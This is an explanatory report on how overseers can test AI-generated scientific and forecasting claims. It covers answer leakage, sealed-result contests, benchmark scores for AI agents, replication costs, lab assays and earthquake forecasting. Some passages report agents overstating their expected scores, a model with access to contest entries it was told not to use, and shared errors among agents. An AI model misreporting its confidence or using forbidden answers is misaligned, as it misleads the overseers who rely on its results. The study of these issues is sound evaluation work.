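Even a little leakage, where a model already knows some of the answers, can make it seem much better at forecasting. If GPT-4.5 had known the answers to a fifth of its questions, and those questions were of average difficulty, its Brier score would have fallen from 0.101 to 0.081, enough to close the whole gap with the superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, gives leakage as a reason to distrust several claims that AI had matched superforecasters, because those claims relied on questions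 with known answers. In four live quarterly contests between July 2024 and June 2025, bots scored below professional forecasters every time, and in three of the four the gap was larger than chance would explain.

Developers can still use past events to improve a system quickly. As Hindustan Times notes, they can give a bot a snapshot of old data, change its instructions and run it again on the same question. But repeating this gradually makes those events less useful as a holdout.

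Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, ran a backdated test on scientific papers. They divided machine learning into 52 topics and chose twelve monthly cutoff dates from July 2024 to June 2025. For each topic and date, a model received only earlier papers and proposed five research ideas. Another model then compared each idea with the ten most similar papers from roughly the next three months, and counted a match if a paper addressed nearly the same problem with nearly the same method.

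The cutoff controlled what the models could read during the test, but not what they had read in training. Li and colleagues checked for memory by comparing GPT-4.1's results on cases from before and after the date when its knowledge supposedly ends. At least one of its ideas matched a later paper in 74.4% of the earlier cases and 72.8% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.3 to 8.5 points, so the difference could easily be zero. The two sets of cases also contained different numbers of papers, so the comparison cannot show whether memory affected the results.

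Li and colleagues recommend a prospective version of their test but have not run it. They would record the model, its instructions, its reading material and its forecasts, and fix the scoring procedure, before the target papers appeared. The backdated test covered twelve months and had all its outcomes available at once. A prospective test covering twelve months would take about 15 months, because the researchers would have to wait for the outcomes of the last forecasts.

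Waiting would remove the leakage, but it would still be hard to decide whether a paper fulfils a forecast. Given a summary of recent research, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, matched at least one later paper in 94.9% of cases, compared with 75.6% for GPT-4.1. But Qwen's ideas were also vaguer, averaging 6.6 on a generality scale from 0 to 12, compared with 3.6 for GPT-4.1. The rater could not see the later papers. Across all the models in this check, the vaguest ideas matched a paper 40.6% of the time and the most specific ones 20.5%. Li and colleagues could not establish how much of Qwen's lead came from vagueness.

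The automatic judge may also be unreliable. In an earlier version of the experiment, human readers accepted only about 46% of the matches a different judging model had found, and they agreed with one another only slightly. A claim that predicts the contents of future papers therefore needs a strict definition of a match before anyone collects the papers, a problem that predicting a number in next month's statistics avoids.

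### Sealed results and the CASP contest

Laboratories usually hold results for months before publishing them. During that time, a tester can describe the experiment to a forecaster, collect a final prediction and compare it with the measurement. Because the measurement already exists, the tester may only have to wait for the forecaster to make the prediction.

The best-known contest of this kind is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since 1994. It tests methods for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The organisers ask laboratories for the sequences of proteins whose structures the laboratories have just determined or expect to determine soon. Participating laboratories keep the structures private until the prediction deadline has passed. The organisers publish the sequences, teams submit predicted structures,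 and independent assessors compare these with the measured structures. The organisers can drop a protein if its structure becomes public too early or the laboratory does not finish it in time.

The laboratories lose little by taking part, since they would have determined the structures anyway and can publish them soon afterwards. Structure prediction also suits this kind of test because a sequence fully specifies the problem, laboratories are always determining new structures, and a computer can measure how far a predicted structure is from the real one.

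Some targets are easier to predict than others, even when their structures are secret. Related proteins often have similar shapes, so much of a target's structure can be inferred from the known structure of a close relative. CASP's assessors therefore separate proteins that have such a relative from those that do not. A method that succeeds only on the first group may be useful, but it is mostly copying known structures.

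Few other fields have a contest like this. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) mention two more, CAPRI and SAMPL, and point out that each covers a narrow set of properties. Their project applies the idea across chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, using AI agents to make the predictions.

### Science Prediction Universe

In each of the project's 116 tasks, an agent receives descriptions of a set of real experiments and must rank them by their measured result. In one task, 13 versions of a chemical reaction differ only in the base added, and the agent must order them by yield. It has eight hours, a graphics processor and access to the web. The measured values stay in a separate container that the agent cannot reach, and a program there scores the ranking.

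The score is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order, averages 0 for random orders and is −1 for a complete reversal. For n experiments without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an experiment's predicted and actual positions. With four experiments, a ranking that is correct except for two swapped neighbours scores 1 − 6 × 2/60, or 0.8. With few experiments, a ranking can score high by luck, so Tu and colleagues also calculated, for each task, the score that only 5% of random rankings exceed.

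Experts took the experiments for 100 public tasks from 85 papers published in Nature Portfolio journals between January 2025 and August 2026. These results are only nominally secret, since an agent could find or remember the paper. The other 16 tasks use unpublished measurements from partner laboratories: variants of two kinds of antibody, conditions for three reactions, and liquids for batteries.

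Tu and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, software framework and level of effort. The table shows six of them.

| Configuration | Public tasks scored | Mean score, public (adjusted for task difficulty) | Mean score, unpublished (tasks scored) | Cost per scored public run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 | 0.478 | 0.420 (3) | $24.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 100 | 0.431 | 0.297 (12) | $9.59 |
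| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 0.424 | 0.405 (14) | $37.44 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 100 | 0.409 | 0.322 (12) | $65.91 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 | 0.254 | 0.324 (16) | $0.22 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 98 | 0.227 | 0.392 (15) | $4.26 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best mean score, 0.478, but that mean covers fewer than half of the public tasks, because a safety filter for biological risks stopped the model on most of the others. It also came first on the 28 tasks that every configuration completed, but most of those were in materials science. Among the configurations with scores on all 100 public tasks, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort did best, with 0.431.

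These scores show real but limited foresight. The median run scored 0.40, which means it put about 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the best configurations beat the chance threshold on only about half of their tasks. The exact scores depend on which tasks the project kept. Tu and colleagues chose most of the public tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's scores in a pilot. They did not select the unpublished tasks for difficulty.

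More computation did not detectably help. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.8 times as long as at medium effort and scored 0.022 lower, a difference well within the noise. The confidence interval excludes a gain of more than 0.031. In 317 runs across all configurations, the model replaced a complete first ranking with a different one, which on average scored no better or worse.

The agents often did careful calculations of the wrong quantity. One task asked them to rank eight molecules by how efficiently they give off light, and all thirteen spent more than four hours on quantum chemistry. The five that ranked the molecules by how they lose energy without emitting light scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Four that ranked them mainly by the strength of the light-emitting transition scored between −0.50 and 0.17. Choosing between these approaches required scientific judgement, which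 the agents did not gain from extra hours of calculation.

The agents also made similar mistakes. On average, the rankings from two configurations had a correlation of 0.52 with each other but only 0.33 with the measurements. The agents tended to assume that results rise or fall steadily with a quantity such as temperature. In one task, the results for six copper–gold electrodes were almost unrelated to their gold content. Seven configurations ranked the electrodes in the same order, following gold content, and four submitted the exact reverse. All eleven scored close to zero, while another configuration, which allowed for an irregular pattern, scored 0.54.

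An overseer who asks several AI systems whether a claim is plausible should therefore not treat their agreement as independent confirmation. Agreement carries some information, since the agents scored better on tasks where they agreed more, and averaging their rankings raised the typical score by 0.081. But averaging cannot remove an error that they all share. The agents' confidence was of little use. In the 63 reports that gave an expected score, that score was on average 0.20 too high and almost unrelated to how well the run had done.

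### How much leaked into the public tasks

Tu and colleagues let agents use the web but hid the names of the source papers, told agents not to look for the results, and required them to stop if they came across any. They then searched the logs and found that a tool had returned something identifying the source paper in 110 of the 1,300 public runs. These runs scored 0.053 higher than other runs of the same configuration, after adjusting for the difficulty of each task. The evidence for a real difference is weak (p = 0.09), and the difference is much smaller than the gap between the stronger and weaker configurations.

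Remembered results are harder to detect because they don't appear in a search log. In 42% of the scored runs, the agent disclosed in its report that it remembered a relevant result. These runs did not score detectably higher, but an agent may also draw on a paper without recognising it.

The unpublished tasks are better protected against leaked answers. Twelve of the thirteen configurations ranked them significantly better than chance, so leaked answers cannot fully explain the agents' ability. The scores do not show how much leakage raised the public results, because the two sets contain different kinds of experiment. Tu and colleagues also could not detect a difference between any two configurations on the unpublished tasks. Qwen3.8 Max came last on the public tasks and near the top on the unpublished ones, but with 15 scored tasks this may be luck.

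### A sealed answer with published clues

The José Penadés case discussed earlier involved a single sealed result. His team studies pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry antibiotic resistance genes. The team wanted to know how one family of these elements reaches so many different species. After years of work, it had concluded, but had not yet published, that the elements build their own protein shells and attach tails taken from various viruses that infect bacteria. The tail determines which bacteria an element can enter, so using different tails allows the elements to enter different species.

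Co-Scientist took two days to produce the same explanation. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

The system did not need such access to get a good start. New Scientist reported in 2025 that the system had received the team's 2023 paper, which already showed that these elements take tails from viruses. At the time, the team thought an element could use only tails from a virus infecting the same cell. They had not yet realized that it could also pick up tails from elsewhere.

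This head start weakens the evidence more if a less capable system would also have been likely to find the answer from the same material. Suppose a system that reasons well would rank the right explanation first 60% of the time, and a weak system would do so 1% of the time. Success would then multiply the odds that the system being tested reasons well by 60. If the 2023 paper raises the weak system's chance to 20%, success only triples those odds. These figures are invented, but a tester could estimate the real ones by giving the same documents to older models or to biologists who do not know the result.

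The case is also a single success, and it became famous because it succeeded. A laboratory with twenty unpublished findings could ask the system about all of them and report every answer. It could also sort the findings beforehand, as CASP does, by how much earlier publications reveal about them. Combining published facts is a valuable part of research, so an answer still has value when clues to it were already published, but it supports a narrower claim about what the system can do.

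### What other people choose to measure

A tester who relies on other people's results can only ask about what those people measured, which may not suit the test's purpose. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticises the live benchmark ForecastBench for including questions about chess players' ratings, and one from Metaculus for asking about podcast rankings. Such questions resolve quickly and without dispute, but few decisions depend on them. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest time horizons. A good score on those questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting many years ahead.

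Researchers are also more likely to publish an experiment that worked. Tu and colleagues' experts then left out groups of experiments whose results were nearly equal, because measurement error could decide their order. Leaving these out makes the scoring more reliable, but a real research programme contains many near-ties. An agent that does well on the selected experiments may therefore do worse on a laboratory's full list.

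The more original a claim is, the harder it is to test this way, because it is less likely that someone has already made the relevant measurement. Suppose an agent proposes a new battery solvent and explains that it will conduct well because it holds lithium ions loosely. Nobody has measured the new solvent, but the explanation also implies how solvents that laboratories have already measured should rank by conductivity. The tester can score that ranking against sealed data, although success would support the general rule more than the prediction about the new solvent.

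The tester also has to choose a measurement that other explanations would predict incorrectly. In one unpublished task, all thirteen configurations scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking ten simple battery liquids by conductivity. In another, none scored above 0.07 when ranking eight of those liquids by the range of voltages they can withstand. A correct conductivity ranking would therefore do little to support the agent's explanation, because nearly any reasonable approach produces one, while a correct voltage-range ranking would be much stronger evidence.

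Finally, the tester depends on whoever holds the data. A laboratory may publish early and spoil the test, or take a year longer than it promised. If it has a stake in the outcome, it could offer only the experiments that suit it, or pass hints to a favoured team. Outsiders may also be unable to check the scoring. Tu and colleagues keep their unpublished measurements confidential so that they can reuse the tasks, but readers must therefore trust the project and its partner laboratories.

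Some of these risks are easy to reduce. Before anyone makes a prediction, the laboratory can list all the experiments it will release and publish a hash of the results. It should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, because a forecaster could otherwise hash every possible result and see which one matches. A ranking of eight items, for example, has only 40,320 possible orders. An outside custodian can hold both the results and the predictions, and release them together on a fixed date regardless of the outcome. These steps don't help if the laboratory measured the wrong quantity or made a mistake in the experiment. An overseer who needs a particular measurement under known conditions has to commission the experiment.

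## Claims that need new laboratory experiments

An overseer who commissions an experiment can choose exactly what to measure, but has to pay for the materials, the labour and the attempts that fail. A company charges a little over $100 to measure whether a newly designed protein sticks to its target, while a project that repeated cancer biology experiments spent about $30,000 on each one it completed.

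### One claim from prediction to result

A 2010 paper reported that a mutation in the gene GNAO1 helps cells grow without a surface to cling to, as tumour cells often can. Cells with the mutated gene formed 1.8 times as many colonies as cells with the normal gene. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which set out to repeat experiments from prominent papers, later tested this claim. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) describe this test and several others that never produced a result in *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*.

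The team first wrote a protocol that fixed the cells, the method of inserting the gene, the waiting time and the analysis. Independent scientists reviewed it, and the journal *eLife* published it before any experiment started. This stage is almost entirely staff time, so hiring more people speeds it up, unless details missing from the original paper exist only in the original authors' notebooks.

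The team then needed human breast cells and a vector, a piece of DNA that carries the gene into them. Standard materials are fairly cheap. The *2026 Price list* from CRG, a research institute in Barcelona, gives €171 to €213 for designing and building one gene-editing vector. Delays arise when only the original laboratory has the material, because the two institutions must first sign a transfer agreement. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, by Errington, Denis and colleagues, describes a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) that its makers had agreed to share. The institutions still had no final agreement more than a year later, so the team paid to make the plasmid again.

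A pilot shows whether the cells behave as the protocol assumes. They did in the GNAO1 test, but not in a test on lung cancer cells that survive the drug erlotinib. After nine days of treatment, about 6% of the cells were alive, compared with 0.3% in the original paper, and killing half of them took roughly 18 times the original dose. Raising the dose tenfold still left about 1% alive. Testing each new dose takes another nine days, although a laboratory with enough staff can test several at once. The project stopped at this point and spent its money on other experiments.

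The controls in the GNAO1 test ran alongside the main experiment, so they needed more materials but no extra time. One set of cells received nothing, another received an empty vector, and a third received the normal gene. Cells with the normal gene also formed more colonies than the first two sets. Without the normal-gene control, the team would have credited the mutation with an effect that came partly from the extra copy of the gene.

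The team repeated the experiment three times. Counting more dishes from a single repeat would have added little information, because cells from the same batch tend to behave alike. A lab with enough money can pay to run repeats side by side, but the colonies still need three weeks to grow. In a related experiment on another gene, the cells grew on the bottom of the dish instead of in the gel above it, so nobody could read the result. A second attempt would have taken another three weeks.

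The analysis was quick because the team had specified it in advance. The mutated gene again produced more colonies than the normal one (p = 0.006). Unwelcome results can take longer to resolve. In a replication on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, the team could not obtain all of the original cell lines, and the reviewers accepted substitutes before the experiment. When the drug had no statistically significant effect, reviewers blamed the substitutes and wanted the team to call the result inconclusive. The team discussed that explanation in its paper but refused to change its conclusion.

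### What it cost to repeat 50 experiments

The Center for Open Science, a non-profit, ran the project with the company Science Exchange. They planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers, and between 2013 and 2020 they completed 50, from 23 papers. They dropped 83 experiments after corresponding with the original authors, and more during planning and review. Laboratories started 76 experiments but did not finish 26 of them, so an overseer should expect a sizeable share of such tests to produce no result.

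Much of the early work was finding out what the original researchers had done. None of the 193 experiments was described completely enough to repeat. Usable data were public for only four, and for 68% the authors supplied no data even when asked. The team needed special materials for 70% of the experiments, and authors offered to share them for about two-thirds of those. For 32% of the experiments, the authors did not reply or gave no help.

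The table gives the mean duration of each phase from Errington and colleagues. The last column is a judgement about what could shorten it.

| Phase | Mean duration | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the experiment | 30 weeks | A complete protocol and data from the original researchers |
| Peer review of the plan | 19 weeks | Paid reviewers with a deadline |
| Preparation | 12 weeks (median 3) | Materials already in a public repository |
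| Experiments | 90 weeks | More staff and parallel attempts, but not faster growth |
| Analysis and writing | 24 weeks | Analysis code written before the experiment |
| Peer review of the results | 22 weeks | Giving the overseer the data straight away |
| Total | 197 weeks | |

The experiments cost $1.52 million across the 29 papers that reached this stage, or $52,574 per paper, more than twice the $25,000 originally budgeted. (The paper's discussion gives about $53,000 as the cost of one experiment, but that matches the total only if it is the cost per paper.) Dividing the total by the 50 completed experiments gives about $30,500 each. The true cost was higher, because these figures exclude administrative staff, donated materials and discounts from some laboratories.

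The completed experiments covered 158 effects. According to the Center for Open Science, 46% of them met more of the project's replication criteria than they failed, and the effects were on average 85% smaller than in the original papers. Original findings of an effect replicated 40% of the time, and findings of no effect replicated 80% of the time.

The team chose samples large enough to have at least 80% power to detect an effect as large as the original. In the animal experiments, this took an average of 30 animals. If a real effect is 85% smaller than reported, the same power requires about 44 times as many animals (1/0.15²). A failed replication is therefore good evidence against the published effect size, but weaker evidence that there is no effect at all.

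### What a machine-written protocol would fix

An agent that plans an experiment can record each catalogue number, cell density and waiting time, and save the analysis code with the frozen prediction. If it also stores the raw data as they arrive, a later tester needs little help from the original team. These records would supply most of the information whose absence delayed the Reproducibility Project. But even if they eliminated the design and analysis phases, the average duration would fall only from 197 weeks to 143.

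The remaining delay comes largely from the experiments themselves. The team started with detailed protocols that experts had reviewed, yet 67% of the experiments still needed changes, and the team could make all the necessary changes in only 41% of those cases. In one mouse study, the tumour cells were supposed to glow so that researchers could tell when to begin treatment. The tumours grew on schedule but never glowed, so the team had to select brighter cells and run a pilot to find a new timetable.

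A more exact protocol would not have prevented this, though a fuller record of the original experiment might have helped the team find the cause. Some of what makes an experiment work is never recorded. Google DeepMind cites knowing how to coax a cell line into growing as an example of the tacit knowledge that AI models lack.

A frozen protocol has to include rules for changing it. For example, it could require that at least 80% of the cells carry the inserted gene, allow three specified ways of raising that share, and count the test as unscoreable if all three fail. These rules let the team respond to problems with the cells while preventing it from changing the plan to suit the result.

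### Binding assays and screening contests

Drug designers often need a protein that binds tightly to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cancer cell. A standard test attaches the designed protein to a sensor, washes the target over it and records how much sticks. The result is usually reported as the dissociation constant, K_D, the concentration of target at which half of the designed protein is occupied. At concentration c, the occupied share is c/(c + K_D). At a target concentration of 10 nanomolar (nM), a design with a K_D of 3.9 nM is 72% occupied and one with a K_D of 45 nM is 18% occupied, a difference that is easy to measure.

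The measurement is quick, and most of the wait comes from making the protein. An hour on a suitable instrument costs only €19 to €24 at CRG. Current prices and turnaround times appear in an example quote for Adaptyv Bio's ordering interface, in skills.sh's *Adaptyv Bio Foundry API* (a third-party guide to that interface), in Twist Bioscience's *Antibody Production Services* and in GenScript's *Meet the AIDD Agent*. An older Ginkgo Bioworks price list shows how price changes with order size.

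| Company | Service | Price | Turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptyv Bio | Binding measurement for one design | $99 plus $17.49 for materials | About 21 days, according to skills.sh |
| GenScript | Rapid ranking of small proteins by binding strength | Under $10 per data point | From 4 days |
| Twist Bioscience | One purified antibody, without a binding measurement | From $127 | From 8 business days |
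| Ginkgo Bioworks (older list) | Binding data for 96 antibodies | $86,000 | About 6 weeks |
| Ginkgo Bioworks (older list) | Binding data for 1,536 antibodies | $844,000 | 6 to 7 weeks |

These are mostly advertised starting prices, and one design may need several data points. Even so, the $30,500 that the Reproducibility Project spent per completed experiment would buy about 260 measurements at Adaptyv's price. Large orders also cost less per item. Ginkgo's list price per antibody falls from about $900 for an order of 96 to about $550 for an order of 1,536.

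Contests use these assays to compare many designers at once. Adaptyv ran one in which 130 entrants submitted 1,131 designs meant to bind EGFR, a protein involved in many cancers. *8x improvement in EGFR binding affinity*, by Cradle, one of the winners, reports that Adaptyv tested 400 of the designs and that two bound more tightly than cetuximab, an approved cancer drug. CACHE runs similar contests for small molecules, in which entrants choose compounds by computer and the organisers obtain and test them. This tends to be slower and more expensive than testing proteins, because a laboratory can make nearly any protein from its sequence by the same method, whereas a new small molecule may need its own chemical synthesis.

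A pooled assay can test thousands of designs at once. In *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*, Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues gave immune cells 12,000 designed proteins meant to recognise CD20, a molecule found on some blood cancers. Cells with a working design multiplied more when they met the target, and 707 designs did significantly better on this measure. Teams' success rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%. The assay is closer to medical use than a test of binding alone, but it gives a relative increase in cell numbers rather than an exact K_D.

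*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) used such assays to test Anthropic's AI models. The models received the names of 16 targets and basic facts about them, then spent 24 to 48 hours designing proteins and ranking 30 for each target. Two contract laboratories, both in the table above, made the designs unaltered, without knowing which model had produced each one or how it had ranked. One target clumped together during the tests, so neither laboratory could score its 120 designs. Of the remaining 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, and the rate was 49% among those the models had ranked first.

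The models produced 90 designs for a target called RBX1, and 28 of them bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an earlier open contest. The best had a K_D of 3.9 nM, while the contest winner had 45 nM when measured again on the same plate. However, pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that the AI had access to the entries in four of the six contests used for comparison, although it was instructed not to use them. That access weakens the comparison with human designers, but the hit rate was measured directly.

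In this case, checking a claim may cost less than producing it. Each single-target session had a $10,000 computing budget, while measuring its 30 designs would cost about $3,500 at Adaptyv's price.

### Why a causal claim costs more

A claim about which candidate binds best is easy to test because the assay measures binding directly. Researchers can use the same sensor, controls and staff for every candidate, and they don't need a disease model. To test a claim that a pathway causes a disease, they have to change the pathway in a living system, show that the disease changes as a result, and rule out other effects of the intervention.

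One paper in the Reproducibility Project made both kinds of claim. It proposed that cells from glioblastoma, a brain cancer, turn into blood vessel cells that help feed the tumour. One experiment measured how active a blood vessel gene was in three kinds of cell. The project completed a replication of this experiment and found the same pattern as the original. Another experiment tested the causal claim by killing only the tumour cells that had become vessel cells, to see whether tumours in mice would shrink.

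The experiment required at least 80% of the tumour cells to carry an added gene that would make them vulnerable. The team tried new cells, new plasmids and changes that the original authors had suggested, but could not reach 80% in all the cell populations it needed. It stopped before any mouse received the cells, so the causal claim remained untested.

A causal claim usually needs several experiments like this. Of the experiments that laboratories started in the project, 66% reached a result. At that rate, if a claim needs four experiments and failures are independent, the chance that all four reach a result is 0.66⁴, or about 19%. At $30,500 each, the four would cost $122,000 before any second attempts.

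### Drugs proposed by AI and tested on cells

The trial of liver drugs proposed by Google's Co-Scientist falls between these extremes. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, used organoids, tiny clusters of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. They placed 10,000 young liver cells in each well on day 10, and on day 13 they added a protein that triggers scarring, with or without a drug. Cells that produced collagen, the main material of scars, glowed, so the team could track scarring under a microscope from day 17. One round took about three weeks, and the team tested 25 drugs in all, including some already known to work.

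Co-Scientist proposed three targets, all proteins that affect which genes are active. Google DeepMind's essay counts them as three drugs, but the laboratory tested them with five. The drug for one target was toxic and did not reduce scarring. Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, worked against the second target, and all three drugs for the third target worked. For comparison, Gary Peltz, who led the study, chose two targets from the literature, and neither of the drugs for them helped. The three successful drugs for one target are not independent successes, so the fair count is by target, with two successes out of three for Co-Scientist and none out of two for Peltz. As calculated earlier, if the five targets were divided at random, Co-Scientist's three would include both successful ones 30% of the time.

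The comparison is also limited because the human side was one scientist with two choices, and the AI side had human help. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that experts selected the three targets from the system's top-ranked hypotheses.

The idea of using vorinostat was also not entirely new. Guan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it reduced scarring in rodents. The review *Histone Deacetylase (HDAC) Inhibitors as a Novel Therapeutic Option* describes a 2021 study in which Özel and colleagues found that it lowered the activity of collagen genes in human liver cells. Finding a promising drug in scattered papers is useful, but an overseer should credit the system with a good search rather than a new discovery about the drug.

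The assay does not show whether these drugs would help a patient. The organoids contain no immune cells, which are important in many liver diseases. The researchers added each drug with the trigger, so they tested whether it prevents scarring, but most patients already have scars when treatment starts. One of the drugs Peltz chose had reduced scarring in two mouse models before it failed in this assay, so either the mice or the organoids must be a poor guide to how human livers respond to that drug.

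The results are weaker still as a test of what causes fibrosis. Guan and colleagues conclude that changes in how cells package their DNA play an important role, because all five of the effective drugs they analysed reduced these changes. But one of these drugs reduced the changes by 94% even though it blocks a signal inside the cell and does not act on DNA packaging directly. One of the AI's drugs, which does target DNA packaging, prevented fibrosis while reducing the changes by only 43%. The same pattern could appear if the changes were mostly a consequence of fibrosis.

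Gottweis and colleagues also tested Co-Scientist's suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose five drugs from the system's top 30, and three of them slowed or killed leukaemia cells. Of three further drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease, one worked. A success rate like this is hard to interpret without a comparison group, such as drugs drawn at random from the same list, because many drugs harm cells at a high enough dose.

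KIRA6 was the only success among the untried drugs, and its results depended heavily on the choice of cells. It halved growth at 10 nM in one leukaemia cell line and at 180 nM in the non-cancerous control cells. Gottweis and colleagues describe this 18-fold difference as a promising margin of safety. However, two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nM, so a dose that halved their growth would slow the control cells' growth even more. Another drug, binimetinib, worked at 2 nM in most of the leukaemia lines, but an earlier trial in heavily treated patients had found limited benefit. The system suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, but experiments on cell lines can't establish whether that would work.

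### Automated laboratories

An automated laboratory uses robots to prepare samples, run assays and collect data. Throughput can be very high. GenScript advertises a capacity of 4,000 designs a day, and Ginkgo Datapoints offers in *Biophysical Characterization Data* to test more than 2,400 antibodies in parallel with at least ten assays. Both figures are the companies' own claims about capacity. As a measured example, Shanehsazzadeh reports that one contract laboratory returned results for 1,296 of the 1,320 designs it received.

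In the earlier time formula, automation mainly increases r, the number of trials a laboratory can start per day. Testing 1,320 designs would use a third of GenScript's advertised daily capacity, but the customer would still wait at least four days for the data.

The case that automation can remove much of the bottleneck is stronger than this suggests, because cell growth explains only part of the delay in ordinary laboratories. In the Reproducibility Project, colonies grew in three weeks, while the experimental phase lasted 90 weeks on average. Even allowing for several experiments per paper and slower work with mice, much of that time must have gone on failed attempts, coordination, and waiting for staff or materials.

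Robots can also try several fixes at once. Suppose each attempt to get an assay working takes three weeks and has a one-in-three chance of success. Trying one fix at a time takes nine weeks on average. If robots try five different fixes at once, the chance that at least one works within three weeks is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%, provided they do not all fail for the same reason.

Some assays can avoid living cells. Twist Bioscience's *For AI drug discovery* lists turnarounds of five business days for proteins made in a cell-free mixture, 8 to 11 for those made in human cells and 11 to 14 for those made in hamster cells. Ten successive rounds would take 30 weeks at Adaptyv's 21 days per round, and less than six weeks at GenScript's four days per round.

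Robots do not make cells grow faster, as Google DeepMind has pointed out, and they do not speed up chemical reactions either. Automated laboratories are also still at an early stage, and governments are paying for some of them. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network, and Britain already has an £81 million facility for materials research.

How much a laboratory can speed up the test of a claim depends mostly on the endpoint. If the claim concerns a molecule, the laboratory can often replace slow biological steps with faster ones, and automation removes most of the remaining delay. If it concerns a process such as scarring, the experiment has to last as long as the process takes. An automated laboratory with enough organoids could test hundreds of drugs against liver fibrosis in a single three-week round, but it would still take a long trial to show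 whether any of them helps patients.

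## Claims whose outcomes are rare or years away

It takes years to learn whether a drug helps people with liver disease because the disease develops slowly. Testing an earthquake forecast also takes years, even though a large earthquake is over within minutes, because most faults go decades without one. In the time formula given earlier, a slow outcome means a long latency, L. A rare outcome requires a very large n, because most trials (here, a year of watching one fault) produce no event.

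Extra money helps more with rare outcomes than with slow ones, because it lets the tester watch more places at once. Suppose an engineer claims that a nuclear reactor will have a certain kind of accident less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The world has roughly 400 reactors, so at that rate one of them would have an accident about every 25 years. Pooling all the reactors makes the test possible, though still too slow for most decisions.

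### The Parkfield prediction

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, a village in California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of about 22 years apart. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, used this pattern to predict the next one. The 1934 earthquake had come about ten years too early, so they treated it as a special case, perhaps triggered by a smaller shock, and fitted a straight line through the other five dates. The line put the next earthquake in January 1988, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2 years on either side. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, this was the first earthquake prediction that the official US evaluation council had approved.

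The window closed in early 1993 without an earthquake of that size. One did not occur until September 2004.

The window was narrow largely because Bakun and Lindh left out the 1934 earthquake. The five gaps between the earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with a standard deviation of about 7 years. If gaps follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the next gap, using all five, is about 22 years either side of the average, which would have put the next earthquake anywhere from 1966 to 2010.

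Steven Ward, a seismologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, made a similar criticism just before the window closed. The Los Angeles Times (1993) quotes him as saying that a series of fewer than about ten events tends to look more regular than it is. He put the chance of an earthquake in the window at 32%, compared with Bakun and Lindh's 95%. The chance of no earthquake was therefore 68% on Ward's estimate and 5% on theirs. When none came, the odds in favour of Ward's estimate rose by a factor of nearly 14, which is a lot of evidence from one outcome. An earthquake in the window would only have tripled the odds in favour of Bakun and Lindh's estimate.

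Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, reject the view that the 1985 prediction was right but late. They argue that a simple null hypothesis would also have led people to expect an earthquake like the one in 2004, and that it differed in character from the one predicted. CISN, California's earthquake monitoring network, notes that the 2004 earthquake broke the fault from southeast to northwest, the opposite direction to the earlier Parkfield earthquakes, and that no foreshock preceded it. Jackson and Kagan also consider the 1985 prediction too vague in several respects to count as a proper earthquake prediction, so people might have disputed its success even if an earthquake had occurred within the predicted period.

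The long wait did produce measurements from close to a large earthquake, which are hard to get. The prediction had persuaded scientists to surround Parkfield with instruments, and the 2004 earthquake struck in the middle of them, according to *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues, 2005).

### Pooling many earthquakes

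Forecasts can be tested sooner on a whole region, which has many earthquakes every year, than on one fault that has one every couple of decades. A group of Californian researchers began planning a regional test in 2001. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) describes the test, in which teams used only data from before 2006 to forecast the number of earthquakes from 2006 to 2011 in each of many boxes defined by place, time and magnitude. The project grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which holds the submitted models, supplies the earthquake data and sets the scoring rules. Because a model's builders don't run the test, they can't adjust the model as earthquakes occur.

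*Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) explains CSEP's original scoring method, which uses the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. If a model forecasts λ earthquakes in a box and n occur, the score for that box is n ln λ − λ − ln(n!). The model's total is the sum over all boxes, and higher is better. Suppose two models forecast the same total number of earthquakes, but model A forecasts twice as many as model B in every box where earthquakes occur. Each earthquake then adds ln 2 to A's lead and doubles the odds in A's favour, so ten earthquakes multiply the odds by about a thousand. This overstates the evidence if several of the ten are aftershocks of one large earthquake, because the formula treats the boxes as independent.

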